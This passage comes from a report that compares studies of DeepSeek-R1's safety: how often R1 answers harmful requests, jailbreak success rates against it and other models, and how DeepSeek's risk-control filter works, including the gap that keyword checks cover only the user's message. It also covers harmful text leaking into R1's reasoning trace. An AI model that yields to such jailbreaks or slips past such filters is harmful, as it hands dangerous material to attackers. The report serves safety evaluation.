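Gemini 3 Pro looked safer than Nova 2 Lite in single-turn tests but far more dangerous in multi-turn tests. In the two Grok rows, turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn jailbreak rate, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning in itself makes a model easier to jailbreak.

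An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks across eight open-weight models. These included DeepSeek's V3.1, but neither study tested R1.

The 2026 figures also need careful interpretation. Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate was much lower than its single-turn rate, which is strange because an attacker who can send several messages could always stop after the first. This is probably because the single-turn and multi-turn sets contained different prompts, some harder to refuse than others. If so, part of the gap reflects the choice of prompts rather than the number of turns. Cisco's team also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. As in 2025, Cisco had a product to sell, and its summary of the study argued that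 companies need protection outside the model and pointed readers to AI Defense.

Conley and Chang were more cautious about causes than Cisco had been with R1, and described their design as comparative rather than causal. They also warned that rates of 0% or 100% can arise by chance when there are few attacks. Their warning was about categories with as few as five attacks per model, far fewer than the 50 requests in the R1 test, but it does apply to the R1 report's category results, some of which seem to rest on about eight requests.

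Their main argument affects the results for R1's competitors more than R1's own. A multi-turn attack could not have raised R1's attack success rate above 100%, but it might have made Claude, Gemini and o1-preview comply with many of the requests they resisted. Cisco wrote in 2025 that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, but the size of that contrast depends heavily on how hard the researchers tried to jailbreak the others.

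## How often does R1 answer plain harmful requests, and how much does an attack add?

Cisco's 100% figure does not show how many of the 50 requests R1 would have answered without a jailbreak. Several academic groups tested R1 on direct requests, and some then added jailbreaks.

### Direct requests in English

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's reasoning mainly from Mila and McGill University in Canada, reports the test closest to Cisco's. The researchers sent 200 HarmBench requests, covering six categories and excluding copyright, to R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models from Meta and Google. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the responses. The table gives the share it flagged as harmful, with the number of requests per category worked out from the percentages.

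| Category | Requests | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 46.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| General harm | 21 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Harassment | 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
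| All | 200 | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

R1 responded safely to 70% of the direct requests, so it had some safeguards. If Cisco's 50 requests were typical of HarmBench, R1 would have answered about 15 of them without a jailbreak, and Cisco's algorithm would have had to get it to answer the other 35.

R1 gave 60 harmful answers to direct requests and V3 gave 36. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally likely to comply. Half of R1's 24 extra harmful answers were about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, one of the most dangerous subjects. R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of the 28 requests in that category and V3 to one, though 28 requests is a small sample. The two models were fairly close in the other categories.

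Gemma gave one harmful answer in 200, which shows that a developer can train even a small model to decline nearly all of these requests. A model can also score well by refusing too much, but this test didn't check for that.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 for excessive refusals in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. R1 fully answered 96% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 98% for V3 and 92.8% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. Cisco employs some of the authors and helped fund the study.

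The study's main test used AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk named in government regulations and company policies. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request. The study reports the share of safe answers, which the table below converts to the share of unsafe answers. The study also includes three sets of cybersecurity tasks.

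| Test | Prompts | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 48.4% | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 92.6% | 85.4% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 50.4% | 17.8% | 4.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench but less safe on HarmBench. It also did worse than V3 on two of the three cybersecurity tests, and both models took part in every conversation in the phishing test.

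Zhou and colleagues also measured how helpful the harmful answers were. For AIR-Bench questions that both R1 and V3 answered unsafely, two reward models generally gave R1's answers higher helpfulness scores. In the phishing test, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for social engineering skill, compared with 2.17 for V3. Two models with the same rate of harmful answers can therefore pose different risks. However, the reward models were trained to score helpfulness in general, so R1's higher scores may partly reflect longer and better organised answers.

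### Direct requests in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and V3 for China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company. Its benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. One part consists of risky questions about discrimination and "violation of values". The published percentages imply 463 questions.

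R1 refused 67.6% of the questions and V3 refused 59.8%. The study rated none of R1's answers harmful and two of V3's (0.43%). Nearly a third of R1's replies were neither refusals nor rated harmful. Almost all of these concerned discrimination. R1 refused only 32% of the discrimination questions, compared with 94% of those about violations of values.

The harm rate of zero is doubtful because the paper's own examples of failures include one in which R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination. Either that example came from outside the scored set or the scoring did not count it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues do not say who or what judged the answers, or whether they ran the model without a filter or used a hosted service with one.

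CHiSafetyBench also has multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognises risky content. R1 got 71.4% right and V3 84.2%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a decline in safety. But recognising risky content is different from refusing to help with it, and R1 did better than V3 on refusals. R1's accuracy may also understate how well it recognises risks. When asked about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, it set out the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option, and the scoring may have marked such replies as wrong.

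A second Chinese study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), found far more harmful answers. The team, mainly from Beihang University and a laboratory at the Chinese security software company 360, wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on the same government standard. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The results below are for direct requests. They omit the standard's fifth category, services with special security requirements, because the team could not judge it reliably.

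| Category | R1, Chinese | V3, Chinese | R1, English | V3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 14.8% | 4.5% | 59.5% | 9.9% |
| Discrimination | 27.3% | 14.1% | 54.3% | 21.1% |
| Commercial misconduct | 28.0% | 12.4% | 69.0% | 11.2% |
| Infringement of rights | 19.7% | 6.1% | 66.1% | 9.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 9.3% | 62.2% | 12.9% |

Ying and colleagues report that the two models' rates averaged 21.7 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese. Nearly all of that gap comes from R1, whose rate was about 40 points higher in English, while V3's was less than 4 points higher. This may be because R1 learned to refuse these subjects mostly from Chinese examples, but the study did not test this. Some of the categories also cover speech that is illegal or sensitive in China but that many English-speaking users would not regard as harmful, so the English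 rate does not measure how often R1 helps with crimes.

### Studies of the distilled models

Two studies often cited as tests of R1 used only the smaller distilled models, which never went through R1's harmlessness stage.

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled model because the full R1 was too large for their server. They sent 1,260 harmful prompts to this model and to a pre-release version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had given them for safety testing. Some prompts used slang, role-play or appeals to authority, so not all were strictly direct requests. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it marked unsafe or could not classify, but not those it marked safe.

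The distilled model gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of these as safe. Among the other 695 prompts, o3-mini's unsafe rate was 2.2%. This still isn't a fair comparison of the models, because the filter may have removed the prompts most likely to get unsafe answers. The researchers acknowledge that they compared an unfiltered model with a filtered service.

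Zhou and colleagues provide a better comparison for this distilled model because they also tested the Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek started from. On AIR-Bench, the distilled model gave unsafe answers to 54.0% of the prompts and Llama to 47.1%. Training on R1's examples therefore seems to have weakened some of Llama's safeguards.

The other study, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Queen's University, Canada, June 2025), uses HarmBench to compare five distilled DeepSeek models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models themselves but copied the GPT results from the original HarmBench paper. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model beside the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

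| Method | Distilled R1, 14B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 41.6% | 9.7% |
| TAP-T | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| GCG-T | 36.2% | 22.3% |
| PAIR | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| Zero-shot | 33.2% | 12.7% |
| PAP | 17.2% | 11.6% |

The direct-request row corresponds to the column that Wu and colleagues label "DR", HarmBench's abbreviation for a direct request, although they describe it as "direct recovery". Only one of the six attacks, TAP-T, got more harmful answers from the distilled model than direct requests did. The other five got the same number or fewer, perhaps because rewording a request can lead to an answer that isn't what the attacker wanted. GPT-4 Turbo refused most direct requests, but TAP-T raised its rate of harmful answers by 48 percentage points.

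The DeepSeek models scored close to zero on HarmBench's copyright requests, so their rates on other subjects were about a third higher than their overall rates.

Wu and colleagues state that DeepSeek's models resisted TAP-T, often with attack success rates below 1%, but their results table gives 37% to 53%. They attribute the claimed resistance to a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network handles each word. R1 has that design, but the Qwen and Llama models behind the distilled versions don't. Neither the measured rates nor the explanation can be applied to R1.

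### How much do jailbreaks add?

Marjanović and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of R1 with and without an attack. They had R1 write jailbreaks for the HarmBench requests, tried these on R1 and the other three models, and again used Llama Guard as the judge.

| Model | Direct request | With jailbreak | Increase, in points | Share of safe responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 42.5 | 61% |
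| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 48.0 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 62.5 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 72.5 | 73% |

The last column is the increase divided by the share of requests the model handled safely before the jailbreak. For R1, that is 42.5 / 70, or 61%. This calculation assumes that a jailbreak never turned a harmful answer into a safe one.

With jailbreaks, the four models answered harmful requests almost equally often. Gemma answered as often as R1, although it had refused nearly everything when asked directly. Jailbreaks raised R1's rate the least, mainly because it already answered so many requests without one.

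The jailbreaks obtained harmful answers to 72.5% of the requests, compared with 100% in Cisco's test. Differences in effort probably explain much of the gap, since Cisco's algorithm searched through many prompts per request and Marjanović and colleagues describe no such search.

In Ying and colleagues' study, jailbreaks raised the typical rate at which R1 answered harmful requests to between 80% and 90% in Chinese and between 85% and 95% in English. The gap between the languages nearly disappeared, so R1's greater caution in Chinese gave it little protection against jailbreaks. V3 did even worse, at 95% to 100% in many categories. People checked all of both models' answers in the jailbreak tests. The same jailbreaks succeeded only 1.9% of the time on average against Hunyuan, a closed model from the Chinese company Tencent. This shows that they can be resisted, though a filter around Hunyuan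 may have helped.

Zhou and colleagues also found R1 more resistant than V3. They used 810 jailbreak prompts from the WildGuard dataset, which succeeded 73.9% of the time against R1, 84.6% against V3 and 56.6% against o3-mini. Another table in the same paper implies a rate of 66.8% for R1, still lower than V3's, and they don't explain the difference. They did not send the same requests without the jailbreaks, so their results can't show how much the jailbreaks added.

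*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for R1-0528, the May version of R1, on 120 direct requests and 96 jailbreaks. It scores answers with StrongREJECT, which is designed to avoid giving credit for answers that comply but contain nothing useful. R1-0528 scored 30.0% on direct requests and 39.6% on jailbreaks. V3-0324, the March update of V3, scored 30.8% and 66.7%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 5.8% and 0%. With samples of this size, the increase for R1-0528 could be due to chance, but its advantage over V3-0324 on jailbreaks is too large for chance to explain.

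### The results side by side

The table below gives the share of harmful answers in each study. A dash means that the study did not measure the rate.

| Study | Version | Direct | Jailbroken | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | Llama Guard |
| | V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | |
| Zhou and colleagues, AIR-Bench and WildGuard | R1 | 48.4% | 73.9% | GPT-4o |
| | V3 | 61.2% | 84.6% | |
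| Ying and colleagues, English | R1 | 62.2% | Typically 85–95% | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and people |
| | V3 | 12.9% | Often 95–100% | |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | R1 | 22.5% | Typically 80–90% | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and people |
| | V3 | 9.3% | Often 95–100% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | R1 | 0% | – | Not stated |
| | V3 | 0.4% | – | |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% | StrongREJECT |
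| | V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% | |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled, 70B | 12.0% | – | GPT-3.5, with people checking flagged answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Distilled, 1.5B to 32B | 34–42% | 16–53% | HarmBench's method |

### Why do the studies disagree?

R1 answered between 0% and 62% of plain harmful requests, depending on the test, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and the judges. Results for o3-mini also varied between tests, with unsafe answers to 1.2% of Arrieta and colleagues' prompts and 29.9% of AIR-Bench's. OpenAI's filter accounts for part of that gap, but AIR-Bench also covers many more kinds of risk, and its judge counted any helpful information as unsafe. R1's 48% on AIR-Bench is therefore not obviously worse than its 30% on HarmBench.

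The two Chinese studies are harder to reconcile. They used the same government standard and language, yet Zhang and colleagues found R1 slightly safer than V3, while Ying and colleagues found R1 more than twice as likely as V3 to give an unsafe answer. A narrow definition of harm would explain why Zhang and colleagues' rates are so low, but not why R1 refused more often than V3. A filter on a hosted version of R1 or the choice of questions could explain that, but the published details are not enough to show which.

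How R1 looks next to V3 on direct requests in English depends partly on the subject. R1 did much worse than V3 on HarmBench's chemical and biological requests and on misuse of a code interpreter, but better across AIR-Bench's wider range of topics. Technical subjects can't fully explain R1's worse results, because R1 was also far worse on discrimination and commercial misconduct in Ying and colleagues' English test.

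R1 resisted attacks better than V3 in three of four outside comparisons, those by Zhou and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, and FlagEval, which tested R1-0528 against V3-0324. In the fourth, by Marjanović and colleagues, R1 gave way more often than V3 by 6.5 percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, 85.9% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 36.4% of V3's.

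## What did DeepSeek's own safety tests find?

DeepSeek published its own safety results for R1 in September 2025 in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). An appendix to the expanded *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same figures. The company reports many of its results for R1 and V3 with and without its filter, which helps separate the model's own resistance from the filter's effect. Scientific American quotes Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's reviewers, as arguing that it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks without this kind of disclosure.

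### How the risk control system works

In DeepSeek's own service, the risk control system acts after each exchange between the user and the model:

1. A program compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in discussions of ethics and safety. If a keyword matches, the program flags the conversation.
2. The system sends the flagged question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, together with 11 written safety standards. V3 analyses the answer and lists the standards it breaks, if any.
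3. The system uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

Under the first standard, V3 must consider that users may have manipulated the model, for example through role-play or leading questions, and must not treat a disclaimer as an excuse for unsafe content. Other standards cover weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm and private information. But a withdrawn answer was not necessarily dangerous, because the standards also prohibit vulgar language, earthquake predictions, advice on bypassing network restrictions and promises to send an email, and one requires answers to comply with local laws and policies.

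The keyword check covers only the user's message, so if a message contains none of the listed words, V3 never reviews the answer, however harmful it is. DeepSeek does not report how often this happens.

### Direct requests

For its in-house test, DeepSeek divided unsafe content into 28 subcategories and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. It then translated them all into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labeled each answer "unsafe," "safe" or "rejection." Unsafe answers fail DeepSeek's ethical and safety standards. Safe answers are relevant and include suitable warnings. Rejections include both refusals by the model and automatic refusals by a filter. DeepSeek prefers safe answers to rejections because a safe answer can tell the user about the risk.

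DeepSeek checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels against human judgements and found agreement above 95%. The table gives the overall results, with the safe share calculated from the other two figures.

| System | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% |
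| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

R1 by itself had the highest unsafe rate of any system tested. The percentages work out to 282 unsafe answers from R1 and 197 from V3, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Marjanović and colleagues also found R1 less safe than V3 on direct requests, using different questions and a different judge.

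R1's extra unsafe answers were concentrated in two of the test's four broad categories:

| Category | Questions | R1, bare | V3, bare | R1 with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 320 | 19.7% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 440 | 28.9% | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 160 | 16.9% | 13.1% | 6.9% |

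Questions about crime account for 51 of the 85 additional unsafe answers. DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour. That is reasonable for the filtered service, whose unsafe rate of 6.6% was about half of Claude's and o1's, but wrong for the bare model, which had the highest unsafe rate in that category of any system DeepSeek tested.

DeepSeek does not report separate results for Chinese and English. Ying and colleagues found R1 nearly three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in English as in Chinese, and DeepSeek's pooled figure could hide a similar difference.

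### Jailbreaks

DeepSeek then collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to questions from the same test. GPT-4o again judged the answers, with instructions that focused more on manipulation.

| System | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, jailbroken | Rejected, direct | Rejected, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
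| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

The jailbreaks raised bare R1's unsafe rate by 60.7 percentage points, while no other system's rate rose by more than 19 points. R1 had avoided unsafe answers to 74.8% of the direct questions, and the jailbreaks cut that share by about four fifths. They cut V3's share by less than a quarter.

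The jailbreaks also lowered R1's rejection rate, from 5.6% to 1.9%, while GPT-4o and o1 rejected many more requests than before. DeepSeek overlooks this drop when it writes that unsafe answers and rejections both increased for all the models. Its example is Claude, whose share of safe answers fell by 33.8 points. By the same calculation, bare R1's share fell by 57.0 points.

DeepSeek's result helps estimate how many prompts R1 refused before one worked in Cisco's test, which Cisco's result left open. DeepSeek labelled each answer separately, so 85.9% is the success rate for a single attempt, using a template that wasn't tailored to the question. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, two attempts would be enough to get unsafe answers to 98% of the questions. The two tests used different questions, and DeepSeek's definition of unsafe is broader, but it now seems very unlikely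 that Cisco needed hundreds of prompts for a typical request.

Several tests support the finding that jailbreaks usually work on R1, but only DeepSeek's shows R1 doing far worse than V3, so that comparison is less secure. In outside tests, jailbreaks got harmful answers from V3 between 66% of the time and nearly always, so DeepSeek's figure of 36.4% is unusually low. Its 85.9% for R1 is well within the range that outsiders found. One possible reason DeepSeek found a wider gap is that a random selection from 2,232 templates includes many weak ones that worked on R1 but not on V3, while outside researchers used stronger attacks that worked on both. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have penalised R1 for its reasoning trace. DeepSeek does not say whether GPT-4o was shown the trace in this test, but hiding it on HarmBench raised bare R1's safety score from 35.0 to 58.0.

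### Does the lack of a filter explain R1's result?

Some of GPT-4o's and o1's refusals may have come from their developers' filters, but DeepSeek had no way to tell. It still concluded that reasoning models "rely more heavily on the risk control system", citing R1 and o1. DeepSeek had measured this reliance for R1, but its only evidence for o1 was a high rejection rate, which could equally mean that the model itself had learned to refuse.

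DeepSeek also attributes the weakness of open models to the lack of a filter when people run them on their own computers. This can't be the main reason for R1's result, because V3 without a filter had less than half of R1's rate. DeepSeek's explanation implies that Qwen2.5 had no filter either, yet its rate of 29.7% was close to GPT-4o's 30.4% and Claude's 26.2%, so an open model without a filter can evidently resist most of these templates.

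### How well did the filter work?

With the risk control system on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 4.3%, compared with 85.9% without it. If R1 wrote much the same answers in both conditions, the system stopped about 95% of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks but only about two thirds of those to direct questions. As a result, the filtered service had a higher unsafe rate on direct questions (8.5%) than under jailbreaks. DeepSeek doesn't explain the difference, but the jailbreak templates may contain more of the listed keywords than the direct questions do, so that more conversations are sent to V3 for review.

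The filter did most of this by refusing to answer. R1's rejection rate under jailbreaks rose to 87.3%, and only 8.4% of the responses were safe answers of the kind DeepSeek prefers. The share of safe answers fell by only about 4 percentage points under jailbreaks and 5 for direct questions, because most of the answers the filter removed were unsafe. The in-house test consists of risky questions, so it can't measure how often the filter withdraws answers to ordinary ones.

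A rate of 4.3% per attempt may give a determined attacker a reasonable chance of getting an unsafe answer. Someone who tried 20 templates on each question would get an unsafe answer to between 4.3% and about 58% of the questions, depending on whether the successes fell on the same few questions or were spread evenly. DeepSeek describes attacks on the model using randomly chosen templates, but reports no test in which an attacker studied the filter and tried to get past it.

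### Does copyright explain the HarmBench score?

DeepSeek also compared the models on six public benchmarks, where higher scores are safer. In April 2025, it took the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent leaderboard at Stanford. It ran the other two, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, itself. DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without risk control only for HarmBench, so the averages below use the same scores in both cases for the other five benchmarks.

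| System | HarmBench | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 97.8 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 67.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 35.0 | 96.1 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 89.3 | 96.1 | 95.0 |

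The models score almost the same on the other five benchmarks, with averages between 95.6 and 97.8. One of these benchmarks measures social bias and another partly measures excessive refusals, so not all five measure whether a model helps with something dangerous. HarmBench is the only one of the six on which bare R1 does clearly worse than the other models.

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that R1 and V3 did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests. This is true of the average scores with risk control, but without it both DeepSeek models score below both OpenAI models. On the benchmarks it ran itself, DeepSeek counted every automatic filter refusal as a safe response, which raises the scores of any system with a strict filter, including its own.

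DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to poor performance on intellectual property. It gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. Copyright requests could have lowered the score but can't account for all of it.

DeepSeek does not say how many HarmBench requests it used, but its published scores fit a set of 300 better than the full 400. If the set had 300 requests, bare R1 failed 195 of them. Even if those included all 100 of HarmBench's copyright requests, R1 still failed at least 95 of the other 200, or nearly half. GPT-4o failed about 82 of the 300, which is 113 fewer than R1, and the copyright requests could account for at most 100 of those 113. R1 failed 96 more requests than V3, and the copyright requests could explain nearly all of that gap only if V3 passed almost every one and R1 passed none.

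The outside tests are consistent with this, since both Cisco and Marjanović et al. found R1 weak on HarmBench requests that did not involve copyright.

DeepSeek's scoring may have created some of the copyright failures. A model that invents a song's lyrics passes HarmBench's official copyright check. But DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge, and it writes that R1's failure to refuse the request for lyrics led to the "unsafe" label. If GPT-4o applied that standard throughout, R1 could have failed without reproducing any lyrics correctly. Wu and colleagues used HarmBench's method and found copyright failure rates close to zero for the distilled models.

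Copyright questions also cannot explain R1's unsafe rate in the in-house jailbreak test. Intellectual property is one topic within a single subcategory that has 40 of the test's 1,120 questions. Even if all 40 concerned copyright and R1 failed every one, its unsafe rate on the other 1,080 would be about 85.4%.

### Is bare R1 comparable to GPT-4o?

In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek sums up its safety report by rating R1's "inherent safety level" as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o's May 2024 version. With the risk control system, it rates R1 as superior. The comparison with GPT-4o depends heavily on the test:

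| Measure | R1, bare | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbroken questions | 85.9% | 30.4% |
| HarmBench safety score | 35.0 | 72.7 |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2% | 75.2% |

The description is fair for direct questions. The 3.2-point gap could be due to chance, and it is smaller than the share of labels on which GPT-4o and the human checkers may have disagreed. GPT-4o still rejected three times as many questions as R1, which answered more questions safely. "Moderate" is generous for both models, because DeepSeek itself classes them as "relatively unsafe" in its discussion of the in-house test.

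The multilingual test also supports the comparison, but only weakly because of its scoring rule. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. A model that rejected every question would score 80%, higher than R1 or GPT-4o scored overall. Bare R1's scores ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu. GPT-4o fell below 60% in Tibetan and Amharic, so R1 was more consistent across languages. DeepSeek reports no jailbreak tests in these languages.

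Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's multilingual scoring rule, applied to the jailbreak results, would give R1 a score of about 14% and GPT-4o about 58%. An OpenAI filter might explain part of this difference, but V3 and Qwen were also much closer to GPT-4o than to R1.

R1 did worse relative to GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own test than in Cisco's, where attacks succeeded 100% of the time against R1 and 86% against GPT-4o. The gap in Cisco's test was probably smaller because its attack could make so many attempts per request.

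Arrieta and colleagues also compared their DeepSeek model with GPT-4o, which had given 79 unsafe answers in an earlier study, about half as many as the DeepSeek model gave in theirs. Because they tested only a distilled version of R1, the result is weak evidence for or against DeepSeek's claim about R1 itself.

DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions, chose the templates and ran the tests. It describes the question set as an internal tool for monitoring its models' safety. If it used the same questions while developing R1 and V3, the models' scores on direct questions might look better than they should. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's failures, so the 85.9% figure is more credible than a flattering one from DeepSeek would be.

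The figure 85.9 is easy to misread because the safety report gives it for three different results. It is bare R1's average score on the public benchmarks, the filtered service's score across 50 languages, and bare R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks. Higher is safer for the two scores but worse for the unsafe rate. The ethics statement in the main text, which contains the comparison with GPT-4o, gives none of these results. It warns that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable.

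## Does R1's visible reasoning make it less safe?

R1's visible reasoning may make it less safe in two ways. R1 may write something dangerous in its reasoning trace and then refuse in its final answer, so a user who reads the trace still gets the material. R1 also works out how to respond in the trace, so an attacker who influences the reasoning may be able to turn a refusal into an answer. Hiding the trace from users would reduce the first risk but would not stop an attacker from steering the reasoning.

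### Harmful text in the trace

DeepSeek measured the leak by scoring R1 on HarmBench with the trace counted and with it hidden. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these safety scores, where higher is safer:

| System | Without risk control | With risk control |
|---|---|---|
| R1, trace counted | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1, trace hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |

Without the filter, R1 scores 32 points below V3 when its reasoning trace is counted. Hiding the trace recovers 23 of those points. If DeepSeek used 300 requests, as its scores suggest, R1 failed 195 with the trace counted and 126 with it hidden, while V3 failed 99.

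The trace therefore accounts for about 69 of R1's failures. R1's final answers still failed on 27 more requests than V3's, a gap that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. DeepSeek does not break these scores down by subject, so most of the 27 could be copyright requests, and the 69 traces could contain anything from song lyrics to instructions for a weapon.

On DeepSeek's other five benchmarks, hiding the trace barely changed R1's average score, which was 96.1 with the trace and 96.0 without it. The size of the leak therefore varies with the kind of request.

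The filter did not completely stop the leak. With risk control on, R1 matched V3 when the trace was hidden but scored 7 points lower when the trace was counted. DeepSeek does not say whether the text it sends to V3 for review includes the trace.

These results are surprising, since the safety reward model scored the trace too. It may have given harmful traces high scores as long as the response ended in a refusal, in which case training would have reinforced both the trace and the refusal. The harmlessness stage may also have been too short, or the traces may have been even worse before it.

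Zhou and colleagues checked the traces independently. They had GPT-4o judge R1's reasoning and final answers separately, with the same instructions, and found the reasoning less safe on all four sets of prompts:

| Test | Safe final answers | Safe traces | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | 10.7 |
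| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 14.3 |

The differences are smaller than the 23 points on HarmBench, and on the cyberattack test R1's answers were unsafe so often that the trace could not have been unsafe much more often.

Zhou and colleagues describe two main ways a reasoning trace can be less safe than the answer. In the more serious one, R1 lists methods that would help the user before noting that the request is illegal and declining. In the other, R1 notes the problem early and looks for a harmless response, but mentions some related information along the way. A judge may mark both traces as unsafe, though the second helps an attacker much less.

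Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, counted how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer. They ran R1 and its six distilled versions on direct requests from the StrongREJECT set and jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set. Llama Guard judged each trace and each answer. In a pilot study, it had agreed with human labels 88% of the time, more often than three other automated judges.

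| Trace | Final answer | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
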